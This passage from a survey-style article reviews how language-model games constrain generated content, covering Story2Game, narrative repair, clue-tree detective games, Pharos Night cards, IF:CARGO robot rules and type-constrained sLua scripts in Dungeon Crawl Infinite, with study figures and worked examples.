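4. The player burns the bush and returns to the dungeon. The preconditions now hold, so the engine changes the attribute and prints the message.

The engine has a fixed set of primitive operations. It can move something, set an attribute, add an item or character, delete something, or display a message. Each attribute must be either a true/false value or a whole number from 0 to 10. The stock of named actions, items and attributes does grow, and later actions can depend on them, much as later scripts in Dungeon Crawl Infinite can call generated effects. A new attribute such as "distracted" has an effect only if some other action checks it.

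Rooms can't have attributes, because Zhou and colleagues wanted to stop players from destroying a room and making it impassable. This also means a player can't light up the forest with a flashlight, because the engine has nowhere to record that the forest is lit.

### Legal code with the wrong meaning

Zhou and colleagues tested 90 new actions, using three verbs for each of 15 items and 15 characters. About 80% compiled, meaning that the engine could build the action and the player could meet its preconditions. The researchers inspected the code and judged that about 60% of the 90 also did what a person would expect, so roughly a quarter of the actions that compiled did not.

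A response to "drop the bag" can use only permitted operations and still be wrong. A correct version moves the bag from the inventory to the room. A faulty version gives the bag a "dropped" attribute but leaves it in the inventory, so the bag follows the player around.

Actions that the system generated in advance for its own stories did better, with 93% to 97% passing, depending on the story's length. Still, 8 of the 32 stories contained at least one failure. The most common cause, similar to the trouble with Hojita, was that the model called the same object "Key" in one place and "Metallic Key" in another. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

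A better model would not make the contract stricter, though. Designers write the conditions that every item must meet in the game with the flask of cold fire, but in Story2Game the model writes most of an action's preconditions along with its effects. The engine requires a hammer for breaking a bucket only if the model lists one as a precondition. The only dependable limits are those built into the primitives, such as the ban on room attributes.

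Those limits don't guarantee that the player can finish the story. A new action might delete an essential key or add an attribute that blocks an older action, as when a broken bucket can no longer hold water. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to older planning techniques that either prevent such actions or adapt the story to them. Zhou's thesis on the same system, *Narrative Pathways*, describes a trade-off between grounding the story in a fixed list of actions and allowing novel events that are sometimes illogical.

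### Repairing a story that can't continue

*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) measured how often free player input leaves a story unfinished. The platform stores the world as simple facts, and each operation has preconditions, facts to add and facts to delete. The system first tries to match the player's command to an existing operation and generates a new one if none matches. In the paper's version of Little Red Riding Hood, the player is the hunter. Killing the wolf too soon blocks later events and can leave the story at a dead end.

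GPT-5 mini played the hunter in 100 sessions with each of three designs. With the basic design, 52% of sessions reached the ending. A second design adds a repair for states in which no operation can run. A model suggests new events, a search simulates what could follow from them, and the engine inserts the most promising sequence. With this repair, 80% of sessions reached the ending, but the share of the player's proposals that the system applied unchanged fell from 44% to 27%.

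Even 44% is low for a design that can turn any unrecognized command into an operation. Some proposals failed because a random event took up the turn, and others because their own preconditions weren't met. The third design, in which the other characters are language-model agents that act every turn, applied 68% of the player's proposals but scored only 0.04 out of 1 for preserving the author's plot, compared with 0.47 for the basic design. Human players might behave differently from GPT-5 mini, and Clerc and colleagues tested only this one story.

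### When the narration and the record disagree

Players see only the text, and the text can describe an event that the engine never recorded. In Góngora and colleagues' system, the model writes its message in the same reply as the proposed changes, before the engine checks them. If the engine then rejects the change that moves "Hojita", the message may still say that the turtle is in the kitchen. Story2Game avoids that problem by displaying an action's message only when the action runs. But the faulty version of "drop the bag" could still print "You dropped the bag" while the bag stays in the inventory.

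Structured state is a common remedy for this, and it protects the record. In *Orchestrated Reality*, Huang, Li and Fang (2026) check every proposed change against a schema, the permissions of the character making it and the rules of the game, so a false sentence can't change the stored world by itself. But they acknowledge that the narration goes unchecked. In one 24-turn session, the narration switched a character's missing finger between the left and right hands, a detail the state did not track.

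In *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, Rahmati and Zhao (2026) tested how much structure helps. They had 33 people play two versions of a game, for 20 minutes each, in which the player interrogates the suspect in a missing-person case. In the simpler version, one model played the suspect from a long prompt. In the other, the engine stored the story as a tree of clues. One model picked a clue that the player was allowed to learn, a second wrote dialogue around it, and a third checked that the dialogue had conveyed the clue before the engine marked it as revealed.

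The share of replies with a serious invention or contradiction fell from 17.8% to 6.3%. In the simpler version, 10 of the 33 players extracted a confession early, for instance by bluffing about a GPS tracker. None did with the clue tree, where a confession required finishing four phases that nobody completed in time. The state may not explain all of the difference, because the two versions also differed in story details and only one showed players a board of clues, which may have led them to ask more straightforward questions.

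Of the 49 inventions or contradictions that remained in the version with the clue tree, 27 were false leads or made-up people and places. The third model checked whether the intended clue was present, and was not set up to flag extra claims. The structure also caused the suspect to sometimes blurt out a clue that didn't fit the conversation, because the second model had to include it.

### Checks that would catch a mismatch

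To catch extra claims, a check has to start from the narration. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, built such a check for a benchmark of 100 stories based on films. After each turn, a language-model auditor extracts the facts that the narration adds or cancels and compares the narration with a ledger of established facts. A conflict ends the run only if a second pass confirms it.

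When the player tried to break the story, the best of six narrators, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, lasted 20 turns in 42% of the stories. Depending on the narrator, 40% to 68% of runs had a conflict with an established fact. With cooperative players, GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted about twice as long, but its rate of fact conflicts fell only from 60% to 56%. In the benchmark, the narrator works from the conversation while the auditor keeps the ledger, so the results show how far free narration drifts but not whether access to the ledger would help.

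Human experts reviewed 100 of the auditor's final results and disputed four, all of them false alarms about facts. This is encouraging, but a review of final results provides less evidence about contradictions that the auditor missed along the way.

For a game with a fixed vocabulary, several checks could work together:

| Check | Mismatch it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write the narration after the engine has applied the changes | A message announcing a move that the engine rejected | Details that the model adds |
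| Compare names in the text with the game's declared objects | An invented witness or building | False claims about real objects |
| Extract changes from the text and compare them with the recorded changes | "You dropped the bag" when the bag has not moved | Anything the extracting model misreads |

The first is mostly a matter of ordering, and Zhang and colleagues' video system already determines the outcome before depicting it. sgongora27's *PAYADOR-experiments*, a published set of prompts, has a separate prompt for describing a scene from the recorded state, with an instruction not to contradict it. In the game with the toy car, the player saw a new description of this kind when they entered the cabin. When they picked up the car, though, they saw the message the model had written with its proposal.

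Conventional code can check recorded state more reliably than it can check prose. *RPGBENCH* (2025) automatically tests whether each variable changed as the rules required, but uses a model to judge whether the narration fits the facts about a character. Such a judge is a useful filter, but the inductive argument that health and gold values stay valid does not cover its decisions.

For the most important events, the engine can print text that a person wrote. In Rahmati and Zhao's game, a player who finds two contradictory statements can select them on the board of clues. The engine checks the pair against the contradictions in the story, and if it matches one, the suspect concedes in prewritten dialogue.

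## Pharos Night and IF:CARGO: what players could predict and control

Some players of Latent Space found it hard to work out what the system could do, even though every spell came from a fixed list of components. The developers of two other games asked players directly about this kind of difficulty. *Pharos Night* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fantasy tournament in which players make magic cards from materials and a written request. *IF:CARGO* (Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle game in which players program robots with rules in everyday language.

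Both games have a deterministic engine, but players still have to guess how the model will translate a request and how the resulting card or rule will interact with others.

### One card, from request to combat

Pharos Night uses ChatGLM, a family of language models from the Chinese company Zhipu. To make a card, the player chooses whether the card is for combat or other uses, adds three materials and types a "spell" describing the desired effect. The game sends the model the spell, the materials, the required output format and a list of "meta-mechanics", the game's effect vocabulary.

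The paper doesn't print a complete card, so the one below is an invented example in the same format. The player types "Freeze them, and hit harder if they are already cold". The model replies in JSON with five fields, and the engine adds the numbers:

| Field | Model's choice | Number from the designers' table |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution condition | The opponent is cold | None |
| Pre-execution action | Strengthen the attack, low | 2 extra damage |
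| Primary action | Damage, medium | 6 damage |
| Trigger condition | The attack did damage | None |
| Trigger action | Make the opponent cold, high | 4 turns |

The model picks one of five levels for each effect and never writes the number itself. The engine looks up the number in a table the designers wrote. Each mechanic has its own five values, so "high" can mean four turns of cold for one mechanic and twelve points of damage for another.

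Players line up their cards before each round of combat. The cards then run automatically, each in three stages. The first time this card runs, the opponent isn't cold, so the opening stage does nothing. The main stage deals 6 damage. The last stage checks that the attack did damage and makes the opponent cold. If the player has lined up a second copy, its opening stage adds 2 damage because the opponent is now cold, for a total of 8. An opponent who expected this could have prepared a card that clears the cold.

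### What the number table prevents

A model that can't write numbers can't make a card that deals 400 damage. It also can't use different scales for different cards, since medium damage is 6 on all of them. If 6 is too strong, the designers can change one entry, as SpellForger's designers can in their lists, and every card made afterwards will use the new value.

The table doesn't help if the model picks the wrong level. *Large Language Models in Game Development* (Johnson, Thethi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Wizdom Run, a game where a model turns the player's study notes into quiz questions at three difficulty levels. One of the student developers found that some medium and hard questions "felt like the easy set". That is a developer's impression, not a player test, but a model could misjudge a card's damage level in the same way.

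Pharos Night limits card strength in two other ways. The magic value of the materials sets the card's overall level, and a player who asks for too much gets a strong card with a severe drawback. Hsu and colleagues don't explain whether the engine enforces these limits or they are only instructions in the model's prompt.

None of this controls how cards work together. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs*, give the example of one card that grants 5 block, which absorbs damage, and another that deals damage equal to the player's block. If the player starts with no block, the damage card deals nothing on its own but deals 5 damage after the block card. Both cards have modest numbers, and testing each one separately would not show what they can do together.

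Such pairs are common. Bateni and colleagues examined all 5,625 ordered pairs in a set of 75 cards from *Slay the Spire*, a commercial card game. The cards strengthened each other in 947 pairs and worked against each other in 125.

The designers of *Slay the Spire* could at least test a known set of cards, but Pharos Night creates cards during play. If its list had 20 mechanics with five levels each, and each card had three actions, there would be 100³, or a million, possible cards before counting any conditions, and about half a trillion possible pairs of cards.

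Even experts who set every number by hand miss strong combinations. In November 2025 the publisher of *Magic: The Gathering* banned the card Vivi Ornitier from Standard, one of the game's main formats. According to Star City Games' *Vivi Ornitier One Of Three Magic Cards Banned In Standard*, a deck that paired the card with Agatha's Soul Cauldron had dominated for months and taken more than half of the top-eight places at each event in a major series.

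Automated play can help when the content is fixed. *RuleSmith* (2026) tunes a strategy game's numbers by having language models repeatedly play against themselves. Four of its authors then played 60 games with the tuned numbers, and the two sides won 32 and 28. Sixty games are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for one side. More importantly for Pharos Night, this method needs the content to exist before anyone plays, so it could tune the number table against sample cards but not test the cards players will make.

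### What 13 players said about Pharos Night

Hsu and colleagues had 13 people play Pharos Night and rate it on five-point scales:

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic meaning | 4.15 | 0.48 |
| Overall experience | 4.13 | 0.62 |
| Understanding of the AI mechanisms | 3.67 | 0.62 |
| Sense of control | 3.41 | 0.72 |
| Cognitive load | 3.23 | 0.75 |

In their written answers, 11 of the 13 players called card-making novel and significant. Five said that unexpected mechanisms had given them new tactics, so players could evidently find a card useful without having predicted it. Six said that the AI's unpredictability sometimes reduced their control. The average control score is above the midpoint of the scale, but with so few players it could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction.

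These results don't show that the fixed vocabulary either gave players control or limited it. Hsu and colleagues deliberately randomized how closely the model follows a player's spell, so the outcome can differ from the request. The control questions also covered the game's characters, which roam, bargain and start fights under the direction of a language model, so a player who felt helpless in a negotiation would have lowered the same score.

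The ratings also combine two kinds of prediction. A player may be unable to predict which card a spell will produce but know exactly what the card does once it is in the backpack. The players' suggestions were mostly about the step from spell to card. They asked for more hints while making cards, and for the game to highlight the features a card had inherited from its materials.

### Players who write the rules

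IF:CARGO removes some of this uncertainty because the model doesn't choose the strategy. A robot moves forward until a rule changes its action. The player fills in an IF box and a THEN box, and ChatGPT-5.5 translates them into a command with a condition, an action, a target and optional details such as a direction or a number of steps. The engine checks that the command matches the game's mechanics, then runs it. If the robot misses its goal, the player can rewrite the rule and try again.

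Hsu and colleagues tested the game with 24 people on eight levels. After each level, players rated from 1 to 5 how predictable and controllable the robots were. Thinking time is presumably in seconds, though the paper gives no unit.

| Level | Mechanic | Mean thinking time | Mean attempts | Mean control rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reacting to an event | 104 | 1.42 | 4.50 |
| 2 | Reacting to an event | 191 | 3.33 | 3.66 |
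| 3 | Picking up objects | 86 | 1.67 | 4.37 |
| 4 | Periodic commands | 334 | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 5 | Several robots | 99 | 1.04 | 4.67 |
| 6 | Several robots | 480 | 4.04 | 3.42 |
| 7 | Several rules with priorities | 421 | 3.25 | 3.54 |
| 8 | Several rules with priorities | 330 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that periodic commands, multiple robots and priorities made faults harder to diagnose. That is broadly right, but a mechanic alone doesn't make a level hard. Level 5 had several robots but was the easiest level, and only one of the 24 players needed a second attempt. Level 6 also had several robots and took the longest. Level 2 used only simple reactions but still averaged more than three attempts. Players also varied widely. On level 7, the standard deviation of thinking time was 635, well above the mean. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the results combine the difficulty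 of the puzzles, of the rules and possibly of getting the model to understand.

The mechanics would all make a fault hard to trace because they can obscure the link between cause and effect, which is easy to see when a robot turns at a wall. A command that runs every ten seconds takes effect wherever the robot is at that moment. With several robots, a delay in one can cause a collision that looks like another's fault. A rule that loses to one with higher priority may leave no visible sign that its condition was met.

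### Two valid rules that conflict

Suppose a robot can do one thing each second: move one square, turn or wait. The player writes two rules:

- IF there is a wall ahead, THEN turn left.
- IF four seconds have passed, THEN wait for one second, and repeat.

The pause is meant to let another robot cross. Both rules are valid, and they work together in a corridor where the robot has five squares to cover. The robot moves for three seconds, waits in the fourth, and covers the last two squares in the fifth and sixth. It turns in the seventh and waits in the eighth.

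If the corridor is one square longer, the robot reaches the wall at the end of the seventh second. In the eighth, the turn rule and the wait rule both apply, and IF:CARGO runs the one with the higher priority. If the turn rule runs, the robot skips its pause and may hit the other robot. If the wait rule runs, the outcome depends on the exact meaning of IF. A turn rule that keeps checking for a wall will turn the robot one second late. If the rule triggers only at the moment of arrival, it won't trigger after the wait, and the robot will keep pushing against the wall.

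The paper doesn't specify which of these meanings IF:CARGO uses, or whether a rule that loses can run later, so players would have to find out by watching. The player in this example could test both rules thoroughly in the shorter corridor and never see the conflict. Luo and colleagues say more generally that validating each command is different from explaining how the whole set behaves.

Smart homes have the same problem. *Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (2019) gives the example of one rule that turns a switch on when a sensor detects motion and another that turns it off every midnight. If someone walks past at midnight, whether the switch ends up on or off depends on which rule runs last.

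Priorities settle a conflict only in the sense that they guarantee a definite result. Manca, Paternò and colleagues (2019) point out in *Supporting End-User Debugging of Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications* that priorities work well only if users can foresee the conflicts when they write the rules. The number of pairs that could conflict also grows quickly, from 3 with three rules to 45 with ten.

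### Finding the faulty rule

Studies of smart homes have examined in more detail the mistakes people make with such rules. For *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) watched 30 people repair faulty rules in a simulated house for a total of 84 hours. Some thought a rule closing the blinds at 10 p.m. would stop another rule from opening them later that night. Others thought rules ran in the order they were listed, or confused a momentary event with a lasting condition, as in the example of the robot and the wall.

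Ten participants worked without help on five tasks each. In 21 of those 50 sessions, the participant misunderstood the logic within a rule, and none of the 21 ended with a correct repair. Other participants had tools that suggested repairs based on what had gone wrong in the house, and 26 of their 43 sessions with the same kind of confusion ended correctly. The participants hadn't written any of the original rules, so IF:CARGO players start with an advantage, but everyday wording doesn't remove the underlying confusion.

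A player in IF:CARGO also has to consider that the model may have misread the rule. When a robot did something unexpected, 14 of the 24 players said they checked the logic of their instructions, 8 reconsidered the route and 2 relied on trial and error. Hsu and colleagues infer from this that players treated the model as a translator, and 16 players described it that way. Checking their own logic is sensible if the model usually translates correctly, but it won't reveal a mistranslation. The paper doesn't report an error rate for the translations.

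Hsu and colleagues suggest showing players the translated rule, marking when each rule fires and making priorities easier to see. These additions would help players tell a translation error from a mistake in their plan, but Zhang and colleagues' smart-home study gives some reason to doubt that players would use them or read the rules correctly. Participants in that study could see what would have happened if a suggested repair had already been in place, but they consulted that display in only 9 of 100 sessions. They also misread rules far more often when the system had written them.

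Another option is to check the whole set of rules before anything runs. *SHACR* (2026) does this for smart homes. It explains each proposed repair and prompts the user to approve it. In a puzzle game, a repair could give away the solution, but a warning that two rules might fire together would not.

Removing free text would avoid translation errors, but the players disagreed about whether that would be an improvement. Eight expected less freedom and five expected to feel less achievement, while another five expected less mental effort. Luo and colleagues describe a randomized experiment with 130 players that found a similar tradeoff in a different game. Players who typed freely to computer-controlled characters reported more autonomy than those who chose from preset options, but also more mental effort and less trust. The experiment changed the characters' replies as well as the players'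 input, so free typing may not account for the whole difference.

### When rules decide which advice fits

Neither Pharos Night nor IF:CARGO was compared with a version that lacked the fixed vocabulary. *State-Grounded Conditioning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs of a chat coach that advises players between and during competitive matches. Such a coach can give advice that is true of the game but wrong for the player, such as recommending a skill the player hasn't unlocked.

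The system moves three decisions out of the model and into rules. A table of about 50 request types determines which information to fetch, so the player's current data can arrive before the model writes its reply. A second set of rules compares what the request needs with what the player owns. If a required pet is missing, for example, the reply must explain the gap and may not praise the team for meeting that requirement. A scheduler tracks earlier advice and stops the coach from repeating itself.

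The researchers tested each design on 200 logged sessions with about 1,000 replies. Two people judged whether each reply suited the player's situation, without being told which design had produced it, and a third settled disagreements.

| Design | Accurate replies | Sessions with every reply accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 61.1% | 20.0% |
| Tool-using agent | 69.8% | 26.5% |
| Rules for fetching information | 89.1% | 46.5% |
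| Also comparing needs with possessions | 89.9% | 56.5% |
| Also scheduling advice | 96.7% | 83.5% |

The improvement is so large for whole sessions partly because a single error makes the whole session count as inaccurate. If a session has five replies and each has an independent 96.7% chance of being accurate, all five will be accurate about 85% of the time, close to the measured 83.5%.

This is good evidence that the complete system gives better advice, but it is less clear how much the rules contribute. The prompt-only version had no lookup tools. The tool-using agent did, but Liu and colleagues had tuned it less than their own system, which they say explains part of the gap. They also added the three sets of rules in only one order, so the table can't show what each would achieve alone. The model still interprets the request and writes the final text, and either step can introduce errors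 that the rules don't catch. An accurate reply also isn't necessarily one that a player could have predicted, and the paper reports no player outcomes.

*TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, isolates one part of the design more carefully. It gives each strategy explicit conditions, such as owning a character who can play a support role. Code marks each condition as true, false or unknown, and the coach can ask the player about unknown conditions instead of guessing. On 197 logged requests, this version was correct 82.0% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a version that received the same advice as ordinary prose.

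The difference appeared when the researchers changed the players' data so that a condition was false or unknown. The coach then misapplied the strategy in 10.4% of cases with explicit conditions and 18.1% with prose. The comparison started from only 36 requests and falls just short of conventional statistical significance, but it suggests that a test on typical cases can miss the main benefit of explicit rules.

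Changes to the coach also interacted badly. On 26 replies, updating the coach's knowledge raised accuracy by 7.7 points. Combining that update with new rules developed alongside it gave a result 9.6 points worse than the sum of their separate effects.

When they ran the same system twice with nothing changed, the second run corrected 38.4% of the replies that had previously failed, which makes it hard to debug by trial and error. A player who rewords a spell in Pharos Night or a rule in IF:CARGO and gets a better result may likewise have got a different translation of the same idea, rather than a benefit from the new wording. Commands in a fixed format should vary less than paragraphs of advice, but neither game's paper reports how often the same words produce a different card or command.

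## Dungeon Crawl Infinite: typed scripts guaranteed to finish

Dungeon Crawl Infinite gives the model less freedom than GROMIT, which lets it write ordinary Unity code, and more than Latent Space, which accepts only spells assembled from JSON components. The model writes code with variables, functions and loops, but in a language so restricted that every script the engine accepts will finish without an error. Li, Rahili and Zhao, researchers at Netflix, built the game to demonstrate the method. Their paper, *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), argues that code written during play has to work the first time, because no programmer is there to fix it.

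The game is a roguelike, in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters turn by turn and builds up a character. Players can spend experience earned from fights on a new ability, which they request in words such as "mobility or teleport". The model writes three candidates and the player picks one.

These abilities are called *talents*. The game also has *status effects*, lasting conditions such as poison, which Li and colleagues call "effects". A status effect contains *hooks*, functions that the engine calls at set moments, such as the end of a turn or when the character takes damage.

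The model writes both in sLua, a version of the scripting language Lua that requires scripts to declare every variable's type. A script can change the game only through an interface of 55 functions that the developers wrote. The functions that make changes, such as altering a character's health or moving someone to another square, are the game's effect codes. Unlike a list of components, a script can calculate which functions to call, how often and with what numbers.

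### Writing a script piece by piece

This invented talent follows the format of the paper's examples:

```
do
  local damage: number = 6;
  NewTalent({
    name = "Cold Fire",
    GetRange = function(user) return 5; end,
    GetCooldown = function(user) return 3; end,
    Do = function(user)
      return user.WithEnemySelected(5, function(target)
        target.UpdateHealth(-damage);
      end);
    end,
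    GetDescription = function(user)
      return "Burns an enemy for " .. g_str.from_num(damage) .. " health.";
    end,
  });
end
```

When someone uses the talent, the engine calls `Do`. The player selects an enemy within five squares, and the script lowers that enemy's health by 6.

The model doesn't write the whole script and then submit it. A parser, a program that analyzes the structure of code, guides the writing in a repeated cycle:

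1. The parser produces a pattern that describes every piece of text that could validly come next.
2. The model assigns a probability to each token. The decoder draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the token doesn't fit the pattern, the decoder discards it and draws another.
3. Once the piece is complete, the parser reads it, updates its record of variables and types, and produces the next pattern.

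| Text so far | What the parser allows next |
|---|---|
| `local` | A new variable name |
| `local damage:` | A type, such as number or string |
| `local damage: number =` | A digit, a sign, an opening bracket, or a name that can lead to a number |
| `local damage: number = 6` | More digits, a decimal point, an arithmetic operator or a semicolon |
| `target.` | A field or function of a character that can lead to a complete statement |

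After the semicolon, the parser records that `damage` is a number. When the model reaches `UpdateHealth(`, which requires a number, it can therefore choose `damage`. It can also choose `target`, because `target.health` is a number, but it could not choose a text variable.

An ordinary grammar can't do this because it describes the syntax of the code but not which names exist. Li and colleagues split the grammar of sLua into small grammars for separate constructs, such as number expressions or function calls, and fill in the names and types that are valid at each point. If the next piece could belong to several constructs, the parser keeps a branch for each and drops those that don't match the text that follows. Declaring types in advance keeps the number of branches small.

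In one of the paper's recorded failures, the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder without constraints set a talent's range to `6 + user.GetTalentLevel()` at a point in the script where `user` did not exist. The parser's pattern at that point allowed only three functions from the script, two of the game's libraries, and numbers. With constraints, the decoder would have rejected `user` and chosen something from that list.

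The parser also has to detect where each piece ends, since a 6 could be the start of 60, so its pattern for a number includes the symbol that follows, such as a semicolon. When one token covers the end of one piece and the start of the next, the decoder keeps the part that fits and requires the next token to begin with the remainder.

### Why every accepted script finishes

To guarantee that accepted scripts finish, Li and colleagues removed the features that could make a script run forever or fail:

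| Possible failure | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Using a character who isn't there | The interface runs the script's code only if it finds someone |
| Reading past the end of a list | sLua has no lists or other structures that can grow, and the interface goes through groups itself |
| A function that keeps calling itself | Code can refer only to functions defined before it |
| An endless `while` loop | The loop stops after 100 iterations |
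| Status effects that keep triggering one another | The engine starts no new hook while three are already running |

In ordinary Lua, a script might look up the character on a square, receive the empty value `nil`, and crash when it applies damage to `nil`. In Dungeon Crawl Infinite, the script passes a *callback*, a piece of code for the interface to run. The function `WithActorAt` runs the callback only if there is a character on the square, so the model can't omit the check.

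The paper's theorem states that any script successfully generated in this way will terminate and run without errors in the game engine. The proof of termination uses induction on the script's length, assuming that all shorter blocks of code finish. An `if` statement runs one shorter block, and a loop runs a shorter block a finite number of times. A call to one of the script's own functions runs code from earlier in the script. A call to the interface finishes if its callback does, and the callback is another shorter block. So the whole script finishes.

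The absence of errors follows from the types. The parser ensures that each call has arguments of the right type, and the interface's 55 functions have to work for every such argument. The theorem assumes that they do, and that the parser and the translation from sLua to Lua are correct. Like Bhattarai and Vu's proof, it requires trusting a modest amount of ordinary code instead of the model.

The parser would reject the paper's own example of a fireball spell, which is a good argument for checking. The script is meant to loop over the characters in an area and call `TakeDamage` on each enemy, but its loop function supplies squares, not characters, and the published interface has no `TakeDamage`.

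The restrictions also rule out some useful code. Suppose a player wants chain lightning that never strikes the same enemy twice. A script can't keep a list of enemies it has already hit. It could mark each one with a "struck" status effect instead, which takes more code and leaves a visible condition on the characters.

Two of the restrictions act during play, and they can change what an ability does without warning. If two characters both have shields that reflect damage, an attack could bounce between them forever. The limit on hooks ends the exchange, but the shield that should have reflected the last hit does nothing. Similarly, a loop that needs 150 iterations will stop at 100.

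### Finishing is not the same as finishing soon

One `while` loop can run 100 times. If that loop contains another, the inner code can run 10,000 times, and four nested loops allow 100 million steps. At ten million steps a second, the game would freeze for ten seconds. A fifth loop would raise that to about 17 minutes.

The cap doesn't cover `for` loops. For those, Li and colleagues rely on how Lua counts. Lua's designer explains in a mailing-list reply, *Why set the control variable of this for loop to read-only* (Ierusalimschy, 2025), that Lua computes the number of steps once, on entering the loop, and then counts down to zero, so code inside the loop can't add more. A loop from 1 to a trillion still counts as guaranteed to finish. The proof also doesn't discuss a limit such as 1/0, which Lua evaluates to infinity. Whether such a loop ends depends on the version of Lua and on whether the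 counter is a whole number.

A budget for the total number of steps would solve this more directly. If the budget ran out, the engine would have to undo everything the script had done so far to avoid leaving a spell half cast.

The types don't limit damage either. `UpdateHealth` takes a number, so Cold Fire would pass the same checks with its damage set to six million. The model's prompt includes the interface's documentation, which gives normal ranges, such as 1 to 50 for attack power and 10 to 500 for maximum health. It also includes instructions that speed "shouldn't be too fast" and that a function that makes characters miss turns should be used "very sparingly". No check enforces these instructions, so a talent that makes an enemy miss every turn would be legal. The repeated slowing and pushing in the game with the flask of cold fire is an example of the same gap.

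Li and colleagues don't say whether the functions clamp extreme values when they run. That would be the right place for a limit, because scripts often calculate damage from the state of the game. Tools such as *ChopChop*, which constrains generated code by its meaning as well as its syntax, can enforce richer properties while the model writes, but the parser can't determine in advance how much poison a monster will have on turn 30.

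### New status effects become part of the interface

The interface grows during play. When the model finishes a status effect, the parser registers it, and later scripts can call three new functions that apply, inspect and remove it. A talent category, the game's name for a themed set of four talents, can include up to four status effects and so add up to twelve functions.

In the paper's example, a status effect called Poisoned lowers a character's health at the end of each turn by the amount of poison stored. If someone poisons the character again, the amounts add up. A talent called Catalyst doubles the poison on a target. If the target has none, Catalyst applies some (3 units at talent level 1). The two scripts work together because Catalyst's script can read and change the amount that Poisoned stores.

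Scripts are still guaranteed to finish with these additions, because a script can refer only to status effects that already exist and the engine limits the hooks. Any invariant that the original functions preserve would also still hold, because every new function is made of old ones.

The guarantee that scripts finish doesn't keep the game balanced. Doubling 3 units of poison eight times gives 768 a turn, more than the highest normal health. Catalyst can't do this alone, because it takes 12 turns to recharge and its poison lasts only 5. But the model could later write a talent that doubles poison and recharges every turn. Each script would be valid on its own, as with the cards in Pharos Night.

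### Descriptions that misstate an effect

Every talent and status effect has a `GetDescription` function that returns the text shown to players. The parser checks that this text is a string but not that it is accurate. Inaccuracy matters more here than in atmospheric text because players choose among the three candidates mainly by reading their descriptions.

The design does help keep the numbers in descriptions accurate. Cold Fire uses the same variable for its damage and its description, so changing the 6 to an 8 changes both. Catalyst calls one function in both places, which keeps its text accurate as the talent gains levels. However, the model doesn't have to write scripts this way. The function that converts numbers to text also rounds them to whole numbers, so a poison that takes 0.4 health a turn would appear to take 0.

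An unfinished script in the paper's appendix has a more serious mismatch. Its description says it heals "every turn" for several turns, but the code heals the user once and then applies a status effect. Apart from its owner and duration, that effect stores only an accuracy bonus. The description is wrong unless the effect also heals, and the stored bonus gives no reason to expect that.

In their experiment, Li and colleagues had a language model judge whether each description matched the code, but they describe no such check during play. The engine could try each new talent on a copy of the game and list the calls the talent made, such as "health −6". This would show players accurately what the talent did in one use, but a talent that behaves differently at low health or on every tenth use would need more trials.

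### The experiment

Li and colleagues wrote eight prompts for talent categories, with themes such as elemental magic, stealth and battlefield engineering. Each method generated a category ten times per prompt, for 80 results per method. They compared three ways of writing the scripts:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet without constraints
- Qwen2.5-32B-Coder without constraints
- Qwen2.5-32B-Coder with constrained decoding

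They ran each with and without "reflection", in which the model receives the location of its error and the pattern expected next, then tries again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored every category from 1 to 100 for code quality and how well the code matched the descriptions. A failed generation scored 0.

Constrained decoding had the highest success rate and the best scores overall, particularly with reflection. But Claude with reflection produced more categories that scored 90 or more, 38 compared with 33 for the constrained Qwen with reflection. The judge may have been biased toward its own output, and with 80 results each, the difference could easily be due to chance. Constraints therefore brought a weaker open model close to one of the best closed models of its time. Li and colleagues did not test whether players found the talents fair or enjoyable.

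The success rates also depend on how strict the task is. A category contains up to eight scripts. If one bad script makes the whole category fail, a model that gets each script right 95% of the time would complete only about two-thirds of the eight-script categories. Some of the errors were harmless, such as the comments (notes for people reading the code) that Qwen sometimes wrote despite the instructions. sLua doesn't allow comments, so the test partly measured how well the baselines followed an unfamiliar dialect.

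The constrained method failed only when the model did not finish writing a script. The theorem guarantees only that a completed script will finish running, so it does not prevent this failure. Li and colleagues stopped any generation that passed 1,500 tokens, by which point the model had typically begun to repeat itself.

Constraints also slowed generation from 18.89 to 7.64 tokens per second, in a test with one prompt on eight A100 graphics processors. At those speeds, a 300-token script takes 39 seconds instead of 16. Two earlier techniques ran at only 2.04 and 1.47 tokens per second, because they spent most of their time converting each new pattern into a complete table of valid tokens. Drawing a token and then checking it is faster than building that table when the model's first choice is usually valid.

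### How masking distorts the model's choices

Discarding invalid tokens has the same result as *masking* them, which means setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. Each remaining token is valid, but the frequencies of the finished scripts don't match the model's own probabilities.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and a valid answer contains exactly one 1. If the model wrote freely and invalid answers were discarded, 001, 010 and 100 would be equally common. With masking, the model still starts with 1 half the time, since 1 can lead to a valid answer. The mask then forces two zeros, so 100 appears half the time and the other two answers a quarter of the time each. The effect can be much larger, as in an example from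 *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) where an answer appears in half of all attempts instead of one in 17. That paper also proposes a lightweight correction.

The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to write one. A correct method would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing without the mask, would end with a valid answer. That chance is 1/4 after a first digit of 1 and 1/2 after a first digit of 0. With these weights, the model starts with 0 two-thirds of the time, and each valid answer has the correct probability of one third. For a real script, computing the weights would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical.

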